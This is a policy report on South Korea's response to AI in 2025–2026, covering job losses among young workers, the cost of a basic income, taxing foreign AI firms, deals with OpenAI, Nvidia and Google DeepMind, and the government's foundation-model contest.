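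Evidence from the labour market is strongest for young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations did better.

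The Bank of Korea found a similar pattern in South Korea. It reported in October 2025 that people aged 15 to 29 had lost 211,000 jobs in three years, 208,000 of them in the industries most exposed to AI. People in their fifties gained 146,000 jobs in those industries. The country's shrinking youth population helps explain the overall loss, but not why nearly all of it was in exposed industries. Companies may also have stopped hiring junior workers for other reasons, such as an earlier boom in technology jobs.

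Other studies found very little effect on workers. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and ruled out average effects larger than 1% on pay or hours. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a study for Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed American workers, but did find tentative signs of slower hiring of young workers. Both studies cover a period when AI was much less capable than it is now, so they are poor evidence about 2030.

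Hassabis does not think companies have to cut jobs. He said in PC Gamer's *If engineers are becoming three or four times more productive* that if engineers become that much more productive, Google DeepMind just wants to do three or four times as much. That works for a laboratory with a long list of unfinished projects. But if a company's engineers become three times as productive and its customers want only twice as much software, it needs a third fewer engineers.

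### Who receives the gains?

Yoo Jong-sung, who directs an inequality research centre at Yonsei University, thinks South Korea can't rely on growth to spread the benefits of AI. Early industrialisation employed large numbers of people, so ordinary households received much of the gain through wages. Yoo wrote in the daily Hankyoreh in September 2026 that growth based on AI replaces labour quickly, and that the government should plan the distribution from the start. The national AI action plan includes an "AI basic society" among its twelve priorities, but Yoo complained that work on it was falling behind the drive for data centres and AI models.

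The gains from AI can be uneven even before it replaces many workers. Demand for AI has brought huge orders to South Korea's memory chip makers. But Rhyu Si-min, a writer and former welfare minister, argued in December that most people's real incomes had fallen since the government took office, despite higher exports and faster growth (김, HuffPost Korea).

Most working Koreans have an indirect stake in companies that profit from AI. The National Pension Service, which invests their retirement savings, owns shares in Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and Google's parent, Alphabet, so future pensioners benefit when these companies do well. Consumers also gain when competition makes AI cheaper, although lower prices would do little for someone who has lost their salary.

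### The cost of 250,000 won a month

South Korea has about 51.7 million residents. President Lee used a rounded figure of 52 million citizens in Lee (2026), in *Opening Remarks by President Lee Jae Myung at the Press Conference*. A payment of 250,000 won a month is 3 million won a year, so the total would be

51.7 million × 3 million won = 155.1 trillion won.

This is 21% of the original 2026 national budget of about 728 trillion won and 40% of the 390 trillion won in national taxes that the budget assumed. With a population of 52 million, the cost would be 156 trillion won, so the rounding hardly matters.

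Yet 250,000 won is far too little to live on. In 2026 the means-tested livelihood benefit guarantees a single person about 820,000 won a month. Paying everyone that much would cost roughly 509 trillion won a year, or 70% of the budget. A smaller payment is easier to afford, but it can't replace a lost wage, and replacing lost wages is the main reason for wanting a basic income in response to AI.

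The gross cost overstates the burden, because the state could recover the payment from people with high incomes through taxes. It could also cut other benefits, but the poorest people would be worse off if they lost more than the 250,000 won payment.

For the 2022 election, Lee proposed a land tax that would raise about 50 trillion won and a carbon tax that would raise about 64 trillion, Asia Economy reported. Together they would cover a payment of about 184,000 won a month. Carbon tax revenue would fall as companies cut their emissions. The conservative opposition objected that the plan would stifle business.

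The chip boom has since produced unexpected tax revenue. KDI's *2026년 하반기 경제성장전략* (2026) describes a planned Future Response Fund, which would save this revenue and invest it in young people, training, the regions and advanced industries. Rhyu questioned whether the government should build up such a large fund while households were struggling. Kim Min-seok, leader of the governing Democratic Party, suggested on 30 November that the state consider paying out excess revenue as a "national dividend" or "K-bonus". In June, as prime minister, he had talked about linking AI wealth to basic income, according to Financial News' *Prime Minister Kim Says He Is Considering Linking AI-Generated Wealth* (2026).

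The state would do better to pay this money out as a bonus than as a basic income. Memory chips have always had booms and slumps, and the state can skip a bonus in a bad year, but people need a basic income most when the economy is weak.

President Lee has been careful about taxing the boom. He told The Economist in June that South Korea would need something like basic income to return part of companies' excess profits to the public. But he saw this as a long-term question, Financial News reported. Two days earlier he had said the issue could seriously affect industrial policy and that one country couldn't settle it alone.

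### Taxing Google's gains

The problem is harder when the profits belong to a foreign company. South Korea can tax the profits that Google's Korean subsidiary reports, but Google records many of its Korean sales in other countries, such as Singapore. Google Korea reported about 365 billion won in sales for 2023 and paid 15.5 billion won in corporate tax. Two Korean business professors estimated the true sales at around 12.1 trillion won, which would mean the subsidiary reported only about 3% of them.

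If a Korean bank replaced 1,000 employees with Gemini, it might save 100 billion won a year in wages and pay Google 30 billion for the service. South Korea could tax the bank's extra profit of 70 billion, but it might not be able to tax much of Google's profit from the other 30 billion. It would also lose the income tax the 1,000 employees had paid on their wages. If Google charged more, the bank would have less profit for South Korea to tax.

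South Korea already charges a 10% value-added tax on digital services from abroad. The tax is easy to collect, but Korean consumers pay much of it through higher prices, so it is poorly suited to making Google share its gains with them. A separate tax on the local sales of large technology companies would suit that purpose better. Britain and France have one, but the United States regards such taxes as discriminatory and has threatened tariffs on countries that adopt them.

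An international agreement would have let countries tax part of the largest companies' profits based on where their customers are. It needed American support, which President Trump withdrew in January 2025.

AI executives' proposals mostly don't solve this problem. In *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, Knight (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that governments could finance a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax. Most of the relevant companies are American, so the United States could collect most of that money and would have no obligation to send any of it to South Korea.

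Hassabis's idea of buying shares avoids the tax problem. A Korean fund that owned part of Alphabet would receive any dividends and benefit from any rise in the share price, wherever Google books its sales. But at an annual return of 4%, the fund would need about 3,900 trillion won to produce the 155 trillion won a year in the example, more than two and a half times the National Pension Service's assets at the end of 2025.

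### Is cash the best support?

People know better than officials whether they need a tutor, a deposit on a flat or a winter coat, and cash lets them choose. Researchers have tested whether cash also discourages work. These are three of the largest trials.

| Trial | Design | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2017–2018 | 2,000 unemployed people got €560 a month for two years, even if they found work | About 6 more days of work in the second year |
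| OpenResearch, Texas and Illinois, 2020–2023 | 1,000 adults on low incomes got $1,000 a month for three years; 2,000 others got $50 | About 1.3 fewer hours of work a week |
| GiveDirectly, Kenya, from 2018 | Villages got about $22 a month per adult for two or twelve years, a lump sum or nothing | No overall fall in work after two years; some people moved from wage jobs to self-employment |

The OpenResearch trial is the most relevant to a rich country, because it paid a large sum, $12,000 a year, to people with and without jobs. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) found that recipients' labour force participation was 2 percentage points lower than the comparison group's, and their annual income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 lower. These effects are modest given the size of the payments.

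If AI does displace much of the available work, it will matter less that cash makes some people work fewer hours. The trials would also be less informative, because their participants lived in economies with plenty of jobs and knew the money would stop. None of the three required raising taxes to pay a whole country, and Kenya's villages are very different from Seoul.

Free services work better where cash mainly pushes up prices. If every tenant in Seoul got 250,000 won a month and nobody built more homes, landlords could raise rents and keep part of the money. Public housing adds to the supply, but it requires land and years of construction. President Lee's "basic housing" plan from his time as governor of Gyeonggi never became law, Edaily reported. Cash also suits health care poorly, because a few people need very expensive treatment and most need little. South Korea already covers health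 care through national insurance.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, who helped fund the OpenResearch trial, no longer thinks cash alone would be enough, according to Knight. He prefers public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of AI computing power. A person with no savings would still have to sell their share to buy food, and its price could vary from month to month.

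Seoul has tried a cash scheme that is closer to the negative income tax favoured by Google DeepMind's economists. In 2022, under Mayor Oh Se-hoon, a conservative, the city began paying some poorer households half the difference between their income and 85% of the national median. A household 1 million won below that threshold got 500,000 won a month. After two years, the city reported that 31% of recipient households were earning more from work. Some would have earned more anyway, so the comparison with similar households that received nothing is more useful than the 31% figure. South Korea could run the same kind of trial with people who have recently lost jobs to AI, and compare Seoul's formula with a flat payment of equal cost.

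## South Korea's courting of AI company leaders, 2025–2026

President Lee met the heads of OpenAI, Nvidia and SoftBank in the months before Hassabis came to Seoul, and his government signed a memorandum with AMD afterwards. These companies discussed far larger sums than any connected with Google DeepMind's agreement. By December 2026, the government had secured many of the chips it was buying from Nvidia, but there was little visible progress on OpenAI's Korean data centres.

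### Four kinds of deal

Money flows in different directions under these agreements, although headlines tend to present them all as foreign investment in Korean AI. The government pays Nvidia, an American company, for chips, while OpenAI pays Korean companies for memory chips. A data centre brings construction work to the country, but foreign customers may use most of its computing power. Research cooperation may involve no payment.

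| Kind of deal | Who pays | Example | Evidence of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales to South Korea | The Korean government and companies | Nvidia's GPUs | Chips running in Korean data centres |
| Purchases of Korean memory | AI companies and their suppliers | OpenAI's plans with Samsung and SK | Firm orders and shipments |
| Data-centre investment | The owners, Korean or foreign | Amazon and SK in Ulsan | A working building with enough power |
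| Research cooperation | The company, the university or the state | Google DeepMind; Nvidia and KAIST | Staff, computing time and published results |

Google DeepMind's memorandum mainly covers research cooperation, with some training and safety work. Google also buys Korean memory for its AI chips, but under ordinary commercial contracts unrelated to the memorandum.

### OpenAI and Nvidia in October 2025

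Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met President Lee and the heads of Samsung Electronics and SK on 1 October 2025. He wanted Korean companies to join Stargate, OpenAI's programme for building data centres. OpenAI (2025) announced that Samsung and SK planned to expand memory production, with a target of 900,000 wafers a month. A wafer is a disc of silicon that manufacturers cut into chips. Financial News put the target at about twice SK hynix's monthly output of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers.

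Analysts valued the wafers at more than 100 trillion won, according to *Stargate Deepens Samsung-OpenAI Partnership*. This probably covers a year's supply, at roughly 9 million won per wafer, because if it covered one month, each wafer would cost about 111 million won, which seems far too much.

The legal commitments were weak. Samsung and SK hynix signed letters of intent to supply memory, and OpenAI planned joint ventures with them for two data centres with an initial capacity of 20 megawatts, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Samsung, SK Hynix set to supply chips to OpenAI's Stargate project* (2025). The science ministry's memorandum with OpenAI was only to "evaluate opportunities" for data centres outside the Seoul area. In return, OpenAI could expect memory, building sites and two very large business customers, since Samsung and SK would look into using ChatGPT in their operations.

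Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, met President Lee on 31 October at the Asia-Pacific summit in Gyeongju. Nvidia announced it would supply more than 260,000 GPUs to South Korea. The government, Samsung, SK and Hyundai would get up to 50,000 each, and the internet company Naver 60,000. 新浪网's *英伟达将为韩国供应26万块GPU 与三星电子、SK集团等巨头合作AI* (2026), which relies on Yonhap, puts the GPUs' total value at up to 14 trillion won.

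Under this plan, Korean customers still had to buy the chips. Nvidia's main concession was to reserve scarce chips for them, which has some value when other countries want the same ones.

### SoftBank, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic

Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, met President Lee on 5 December 2025, though Kim Yong-beom later placed the meeting in November. Arm, a British processor designer that SoftBank controls, signed a memorandum with South Korea's industry ministry on training about 1,400 chip designers. South Korea is strong in memory chips but has fewer specialists in processor design.

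Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had already announced a data centre in Ulsan with SK, and President Lee attended the launch there on 20 June 2025, about two weeks after he took office. In October, AWS said it would spend another $5 billion on Korean data centres by 2031. The Ulsan centre is due to open in the second half of 2027 (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026, *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts*). SK and Amazon originally planned about 100 megawatts, but SK Telecom said in July 2026 that it wanted to expand the site to 1,000 megawatts.

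Microsoft agreed to its main Korean partnership in September 2024, before President Lee took office. The five-year agreement with the telephone company KT covers AI and cloud services and is worth 2.4 trillion won. In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would open an office in Seoul. South Korea was among the five countries that used Anthropic's Claude models most, so the company had a commercial reason to come whether or not the government invited it.

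### The deals of summer 2026

Huang returned to Seoul in early June, six weeks after Hassabis's visit. His biggest agreement was with SK Telecom, which plans to build a gigawatt-scale "AI cloud" in South Korea by 2027 using Nvidia's chips and software. *Dream factory* (Park Chan-kyong, 2026) reports that observers saw Huang's agreements as a long-term road map, while experts warned against too much optimism. The deal combines data-centre investment with chip sales, because SK Telecom would presumably have to buy many Nvidia GPUs.

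President Lee visited San Francisco in July, and Bae signed the memorandum there with AMD on its planned research centre. The next day, KAIST announced its joint laboratory with Nvidia, the closest comparison to Google DeepMind's agreement. According to *KAIST·엔비디아, 'AI 공동연구소' 설립한다* (김, 2026), the first five years are worth $300 million, including computing resources worth $50 million a year. If the total includes all five years of computing, the computing accounts for $250 million of it.

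The laboratory will support at least ten KAIST researchers a year and offer each an internship at Nvidia. Its director, Kim Hyun-woo, was to move from Nvidia to KAIST in August. Google DeepMind has published no such details for its own Korean programme. But Nvidia benefits directly when researchers learn to use its chips and open Nemotron models, and much of its contribution is computing on its own hardware.

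A day later, Nvidia and Seoul National University announced plans for an AI technology centre, whose subjects include AI for science, according to iNews24. Both universities on Google DeepMind's list of possible partners were therefore also working with Nvidia by the end of July. Nvidia's involvement needn't hurt Google DeepMind, since a biologist could run AlphaFold on Nvidia's chips, but Google DeepMind's Korean projects would have to compete for researchers' time.

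The table compares the main deals.

| Company and date | Promise | What South Korea offered | Legal form | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, June 2025 | Data centre in Ulsan with SK | A site, power and a Korean partner | Commercial investment | Due to open in the second half of 2027 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Demand for 900,000 memory wafers a month; two data centres | Memory, sites and business customers | Letters of intent and memoranda | Wafer figure still only a target; data centres under discussion in September |
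| Nvidia, October 2025 | More than 260,000 GPUs | Government and corporate buyers | Supply plan with separate purchases | Equivalent of 21,000 B200 GPUs secured for the government |
| SoftBank's Arm, December 2025 | Training for 1,400 chip designers | Trainees and an industry to employ them | Memorandum | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Joint research, internships, safety work; a Google campus | Scientists, data and research projects | Memorandum | No opening or interns announced |
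| Nvidia, June 2026 | Gigawatt-scale AI cloud with SK Telecom | A company to build and run it | Agreement between companies | Planned for 2027 |
| Nvidia, July 2026 | $300 million laboratory with KAIST | Researchers and university premises | Agreement with the university | Director named |
| AMD, July 2026 | Research centre with hundreds of jobs | Engineers and research partners | Memorandum | Due by the end of the year |

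### How many Nvidia chips the government has

On 13 November 2026, Bae gave the most detailed account so far of the Nvidia plan. The government aims to get 50,000 GPUs, buying about 35,000 itself and getting the other 15,000 through a planned National AI Computing Center. It had secured about 21,000 and expected another 14,000 by early 2027, according to *배경훈 부총리 "젠슨 황 사임에도 GPU 공급·협력 계속"* (안, 2026). The government had 42% of its target, or about 8% of the 260,000 planned for the whole country. Bae gave no figures for the 210,000 meant for companies.

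Bae converted the government's purchases into the equivalent number of B200s, an Nvidia model from 2024, rather than counting physical chips. In June the ministry chose Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group for a project to buy about 10,000 new GPUs for around 2 trillion won (최, *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*, 2026). By late November the year's purchases were equivalent to about 19,000 B200s, and the first systems with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips had arrived (이데일리, *B200 1.9만장·베라 루빈 국내 도입…NIPA, 내년 AI 산업 풀스택 지원*, 2026). Newer chips are more powerful, which probably explains most of the difference. Converting to B200s is a sensible way to measure computing power, but it means the government can reach "50,000 GPUs" with far fewer chips.

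The cost is also higher than in the early headline figures, which worked out at about 54 million won per GPU (14 trillion won for 260,000). The 2026 project cost about 200 million won per GPU, although its budget also covers installation and operation. For 2027 the ministry planned to spend about 4 trillion won on 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, or 400 million won each, according to *정부, GPU 확보전 내년 '베라 루빈' 1만장 올인* (최, 2026).

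From 30 October to 11 December, the government lent 480 of its new Nvidia B300 GPUs free of charge to small companies, universities and research institutes. *최신 엔비디아 B300 GPU 480장 산·학·연에 '첫' 지원* (최, 2026) describes this as a trial before a regular service in 2027. The GPUs filled 60 servers, and each project got one to four servers, so the trial had room for 15 to 60 projects.

### Why the government wants these deals

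Kim Yong-beom said in his briefing on Hassabis's visit that AI industry leaders came to South Korea because it had competitive semiconductors, world-class factories, stable infrastructure and outstanding people. He said working with these leaders would make the country's strategic value "irreplaceable".

The argument about chips is strong, but they belong to Samsung and SK hynix, which can sell them without the president's help. The government itself can offer building permits, electricity, research data and government contracts. South Korea's infrastructure is also less dependable than Kim suggested. Two months later, the industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, said the chip industry could no longer rely on the Seoul region alone because of limits on power and water.

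The wider aim is to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Nobody has defined exactly what this requires, since a country can rank third in chips and tenth in models. Tortoise Media's Global AI Index ranked South Korea sixth in 2024. Stanford University's AI Index has repeatedly left out Korean models, and the government now plans to collect information about them and send it to foreign evaluators, according to *"韓 모델 또 누락"…'AI 3강' 노린 정부, 스탠포드 지표 정조준* (장, 2026). This could correct omissions, but it could also raise the country's ranking without any improvement in its AI.

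### The June 2026 investment plan

On 29 June President Lee presented three "mega projects" for semiconductors, AI data centres and "physical AI" (AI that controls robots and other machines). *South Korea AI investment* (Dina, 2026) puts the plan's total at about 1,350 trillion won ($880 billion) over a decade, nearly twice the 2026 national budget. Samsung and SK hynix are to provide 800 trillion won of this for four memory factories in the south-west. The government promised faster permits, power and water, and wants to bring the factories forward by up to 12 years, to the mid-2030s.

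The plan also aims for 18.4 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2035, as Telecompaper's *South Korea targets over 18GW of data centre capacity under AI mega-project* reported. Work on the first large site began soon afterwards, on 28 November, when President Lee attended the groundbreaking in Donghae, on the east coast. The Korean company GS is building the 2.4-gigawatt campus in two equal phases and wants to open the first in 2029. Lee called the global AI race "a silent war" and said the campus would help attract early investment from global companies, according to The Korea Herald's *Lee vows all-out efforts to lead AI race at data center groundbreaking* (2026).

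GS's budget suggests the national plan leaves out some of the cost. GS expects to spend up to 120 trillion won, or 50 trillion won per gigawatt, including GPUs and memory. At that price, 18.4 gigawatts would cost 920 trillion won. After the memory factories, the plan has only about 550 trillion won left for data centres and robots combined. Either the total excludes many of the data centres' chips, or the government expects chips to become much cheaper.

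The June plan depends far more on Korean companies than on foreign ones, and Google DeepMind has no announced role in it. Korean companies can also invest abroad. *SK to build AI data center in Japan* (Nam, 2026) reported in June that SK's plans there had raised questions about whether its strategy conflicted with the government's push for domestic investment.

### The Global AI Hub

President Lee told Hassabis that his government was planning a "Global AI Hub" and asked Google DeepMind to join as a key partner. Hassabis praised the idea and said Google would be interested, according to The Asia Business Daily.

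The hub is a project in which staff from international organisations and Korean partners would use AI on problems such as climate change, disease, hunger and the needs of refugees. The Korean government wants these organisations to do some of their AI work in the country. *배경훈 "글로벌AI 허브 곧 출범"...50개국 앞에서 국제협력 구상 제시* (박, 2026) lists nine organisations and no companies. The nine include the World Health Organization, the UN refugee agency, the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank and three other development banks.

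South Korea has two other projects with similar names:

- The Asia-Pacific AI hub, which Electronic Times described as separate from the Global AI Hub, came out of the Gyeongju summit and would include a special district for AI.
- The "global AI innovation hubs" are Korean offices abroad that help the country's companies export. The Asia Business Daily reported that the government would convert seven existing IT support centres for this purpose.

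South Korea has made slow but steady progress on the Global AI Hub. It signed a letter of intent with six UN bodies in Geneva in March 2026. In April the National Assembly approved a supplementary budget that included 500 million won for choosing a site, Electronic Times reported. All nine organisations sent senior officials to a ceremony in Seoul on 21 May. On 19 October Bae told ministers and officials from about 50 countries that the hub would launch "soon".

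The hub still had no site in late November. Incheon, one of the places competing to host it, expected the government to invite bids in December, receive them in January and choose a winner around February 2027 (김, 2026, *인천시, '글로벌 AI 허브' 유치 본격화…다음달 16일 AI 협의체 출범*). The hub could launch as an organisation before it has a building, so Bae's statement may still prove correct.

Kim Dong-hwan, who runs the Korean AI company 42Maru, supports the hub but warned in Electronic Times that it would probably remain a diplomatic symbol if it had no connection to Korean industry. He wants Korean companies and institutes to carry out its public projects and trials. Google DeepMind could contribute its weather forecasts, which aid agencies could use to prepare for floods, for example. Neither side appears to have announced that Google has joined the hub or said what Google would do there.

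### Why the companies come

Memory is the most pressing reason. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks DRAM chips so that data can move quickly. Samsung and SK hynix together had nearly 80% of the HBM market in October 2025, so an AI company that wants more computing power can hardly avoid them.

The shortage had worsened by the time Altman returned to South Korea at the end of October 2026. Samsung had sold its entire HBM supply for 2027, and SK hynix had allocated its production through 2029, partly through contracts it was still negotiating. *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) also reported a forecast that average HBM prices would rise 121% in 2027, partly because customers were moving to more expensive types. Altman met about 50 Samsung executives and had lunch with SK's chairman.

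South Koreans are also valuable customers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the country had the second-most paying ChatGPT subscribers, after the United States. By September 2026 the company was testing advertisements on some Korean users and had made Samsung SDS a pilot partner for its cybersecurity programme. It was also talking to several Korean companies about running its models on computers inside the country.

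Google has some of the same motives, since it sells Gemini in South Korea and needs Korean memory. It also had a dispute with the government over exporting map data, which Kim Yong-beom called "completely unrelated" to Hassabis's visit. A research agreement requires little of Google and may improve its relations with the government, the scientists and the chip makers. This gives Google a reason to announce an agreement before anyone has worked out the projects, though it doesn't make the research less useful.

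### Stargate Korea, from announcement to result

Sceptics can point to OpenAI's Korean data centres, which were announced long before any result. In October 2025 the plan already had a president's backing, involved two of the country's richest business groups and specified an initial capacity of 20 megawatts. That is enough to run and cool perhaps 10,000 modern AI chips, and less than a hundredth of the capacity GS is planning in Donghae.

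Eleven months later, Kim Kyung-hoon, the head of OpenAI Korea, said the project was taking longer than expected. He said the technology had changed so fast that OpenAI now needed a somewhat different data centre from the one it had imagined the previous October. He would have liked to announce more for the Korean office's first anniversary, but it was still a little early, according to 안 (2026), in *삼성·SK와 짓는 '스타게이트 코리아'…오픈AI "예상보다 시간 걸려"*. Neither OpenAI nor its partners appear to have announced the start of construction by early December.

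Kim Kyung-hoon's explanation is plausible, because a data centre designed for 2025 chips might not have enough power or cooling for newer ones. But the October agreements required so little that OpenAI could change its mind about the design without breaking any of them, since its partners had agreed only to "explore" and "assess". Jie describes the wafer figure as a production target, not a binding order, although many readers in 2025 could easily have taken it for a sale.

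The sceptics' case is weaker for deals in which buyers or owners have committed money. The government has received Nvidia chips, and Amazon and SK have an opening date for their Ulsan project. The slowest projects began with promises to look for opportunities. Google DeepMind's agreement is more like these, although research projects need no power station and can start with a few people.

Nvidia announced on 12 November that Huang had resigned as chief executive and left the board. The science ministry met the company the next morning, and Nvidia confirmed that it would still supply the 260,000 GPUs it had promised, as EconoTimes' *South Korea's Bae Says Nvidia Reaffirmed 260,000-GPU Plan* (2026) reported. Google has less incentive to send the researchers that Hassabis discussed than Nvidia has to deliver the GPUs. Nvidia earns money on every GPU it delivers, while Google would have to pay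 the researchers' salaries and do without them elsewhere.

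## Sovereign AI and reliance on foreign companies

Sovereign AI is a country's ability to build and run important AI systems without depending on foreign suppliers. No country has it completely, and even American AI companies need Korean memory chips. One practical way to judge a country's dependence is to ask what would keep working if a foreign supplier stopped selling to it tomorrow. An Nvidia chip in a Korean data centre would still run, and so would a model that researchers had already downloaded, but a model they use over the internet could become unavailable the same day.

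### Chips, data centres, models, data and people

South Korea's position in late 2026 differs a good deal from one layer of AI to the next.

| Layer | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The leading makers of high-bandwidth memory | AI processors come mainly from Nvidia |
| Data centres | Korean companies build and own large sites | The main public centre is due only in 2028 |
| Models | Several teams can train large models from scratch | Well behind the best American models |
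| Data | Decades of records at public research institutes | Scattered, and much of it not ready for AI |
| Skilled people | Strong universities and about 16,000 specialists at public institutes | Foreign companies recruit from the same pool |

Work on the public National AI Computing Center began on 3 August 2026 in Haenam, in the far south-west. It will cost about 2.5 trillion won and hold 15,000 AI chips, including some Korean ones, ZDNet Korea reported. A company led by Samsung SDS will build and run it. If most of the chips are Nvidia's, the most valuable equipment in this Korean-run centre will be American.

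### The independent foundation model project

The government's main effort to develop AI models is a contest known as 독파모 (Dokpamo). In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams to build Korean foundation models: LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. The ministry gives them GPUs and data, tests their models in stages and drops the weakest.

In January 2026 the ministry dropped two teams, Naver Cloud and NC AI, although observers had expected it to drop only one. Originality was a deciding criterion, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026). Naver had used an image-processing component from the Chinese company Alibaba. The strict rule makes sense for this purpose, since a team that borrows a component may not know how to build the next version alone. The ministry then recruited a small company, Motif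 Technologies, as a replacement.

Motif finished last overall in the second round. iNews24 reported that its model nevertheless scored highest of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and practical work. The table combines the index scores with the ministry's marks from *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026).

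| Team | Index score | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

The index counted for only 25 of the 100 marks, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth about 4 marks. LG more than made up the difference with its marks from users and experts. There were complaints that models had been tuned to the tests, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation. The ministry may well have kept the three most usable models, but it dropped the one closest to the frontier.

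The Korean models are still some way behind the best ones. In *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, from November 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's model 65 points on its index. The project's target is at least 95% of the performance of the best models from the previous six months, which would be about 62 points on this index. The best surviving team had 37 in August. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the American model is three months newer and Artificial Analysis may have changed the index in between. The Korean teams will also have better models by the end of the third round in January, but 25 points is a lot to gain in five months.

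Lim Woo-hyung, LG's co-director of AI research, said small models alone would not close the gap with the global technology companies (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*). SK Telecom also enlarged its model between rounds, from 519 billion parameters to 688 billion. Larger models need more chips, which the state helps supply.

### How much the state is spending

The government had spent more than 200 billion won on the project by the end of the second round, according to Herald Economy's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 '독파모'…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026). For the third round, it is giving each team GPUs that would cost about 40 billion won to rent for six months, or 120 billion won for all three teams, according to 안's *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (2026).

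Officials spoke of "about 1,000" GPUs without making clear whether that was for each team or for all three. It was probably for each team, since the rent would then be roughly 9,000 won per GPU per hour, a plausible commercial price. If the three teams shared 1,000, the rent would be about 27,000 won, which seems far too high.

The ministry no longer believes this is enough. Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister, told ZDNet Korea that the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April had prompted a review, and that companies and experts agreed the competition had moved to another level. Bae said in July that the existing support could hardly produce a model of that class.

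The ministry therefore plans a second, much larger project for "frontier AI". The state would invest about 4.7 trillion won and private investors a similar amount, according to 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*. The ministry wanted to invite applications in December, once the National Assembly had approved the budget, and choose whom to fund as early as February 2027. It expects to pick the two final teams of the original project that month and support them until the end of 2027. An expert judge in the contest, who came from the AI industry, complained that it was confusing to launch the new project before the old one had produced its winners.

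Ryu called it unrealistic to aim for parity with the American companies, but thought this much money might be enough to build a model close to the best Chinese open models. Electronic Times reported a more ambitious goal of surpassing the open models of Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

One objection to the Korean projects is that South Korea would be spending trillions of won when anyone can already download those Chinese models for free. Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, opened his defence of the projects with this objection. American models are better, Chinese ones are cheap, and ChatGPT had 23.45 million monthly users in South Korea in April. The best reply is probably that people don't learn how to build the next model by downloading a free one. Chinese companies could stop publishing their models at any time, and the last free version would soon be out of date.

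### Where Korean models are already useful

A domestic model can be useful to the government without being the best in the world. In May 2026 the science ministry began using Upstage's Solar Open to help 166 committee members review research budgets. The system summarises proposals, finds similar earlier projects and drafts reports. It is closed to outside networks and passed a security check by the National Intelligence Service, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government R&D Budget Review Led by AI with Upstage Participation* (2026).

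The example is weaker evidence for sovereign AI than it looks, because the ministry said it chose Solar Open for being light enough to run on limited hardware. A downloaded foreign model could also run on a closed network. But the government would need more confidence in a model's origins for military work. Edaily's *내년 독파모 3차 모델 나오면 국방에 즉시 적용해야* (2026) reports a proposal to adapt the third-round models for the armed forces as soon as they come out.

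Under K-Moonshot, the domestic models also serve as the common base for specialised models in science. The ministry's February strategy paper also calls for an independent model that can reason about scientific literature. It cites AlphaFold 3 and GraphCast, an earlier Google weather model, as examples of large technology companies entering this market in earnest. Two months later, the ministry signed its memorandum with Google DeepMind, which made both models.

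The two policies conflict less than they seem to. The contest's models are general language models, so they compete with Gemini but can't replace AlphaFold. The main overlap is between AI co-scientist and the planned Korean AI scientist.

### Would researchers become dependent on Google's tools?

The argument that the agreement weakens South Korea's sovereignty has three premises: Korean researchers will come to rely on tools that Google can withdraw or reprice, Google will get their data and ideas, and Google will hire the best researchers. If all three are true, South Korea could publish more good science while becoming less able to do it on its own.

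South Korea risks losing access to foreign AI models. Ryu said that the American government had halted the release of Mythos Preview in April and that South Korea had struggled to join Project Glasswing, a programme for selected users of the model, News Tomato reported. He was explaining why his ministry needed a larger budget, so he had reason to stress the difficulty. But the episode suggests that even a contract that stopped Google from raising its prices wouldn't protect South Korea from American export restrictions.

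Some tools make a laboratory more dependent on Google than others. Researchers who have downloaded AlphaFold 2 can keep using it whatever Google decides. AlphaEvolve and AI co-scientist run on Google's computers, so Google can change the price, replace the underlying model or close the service.

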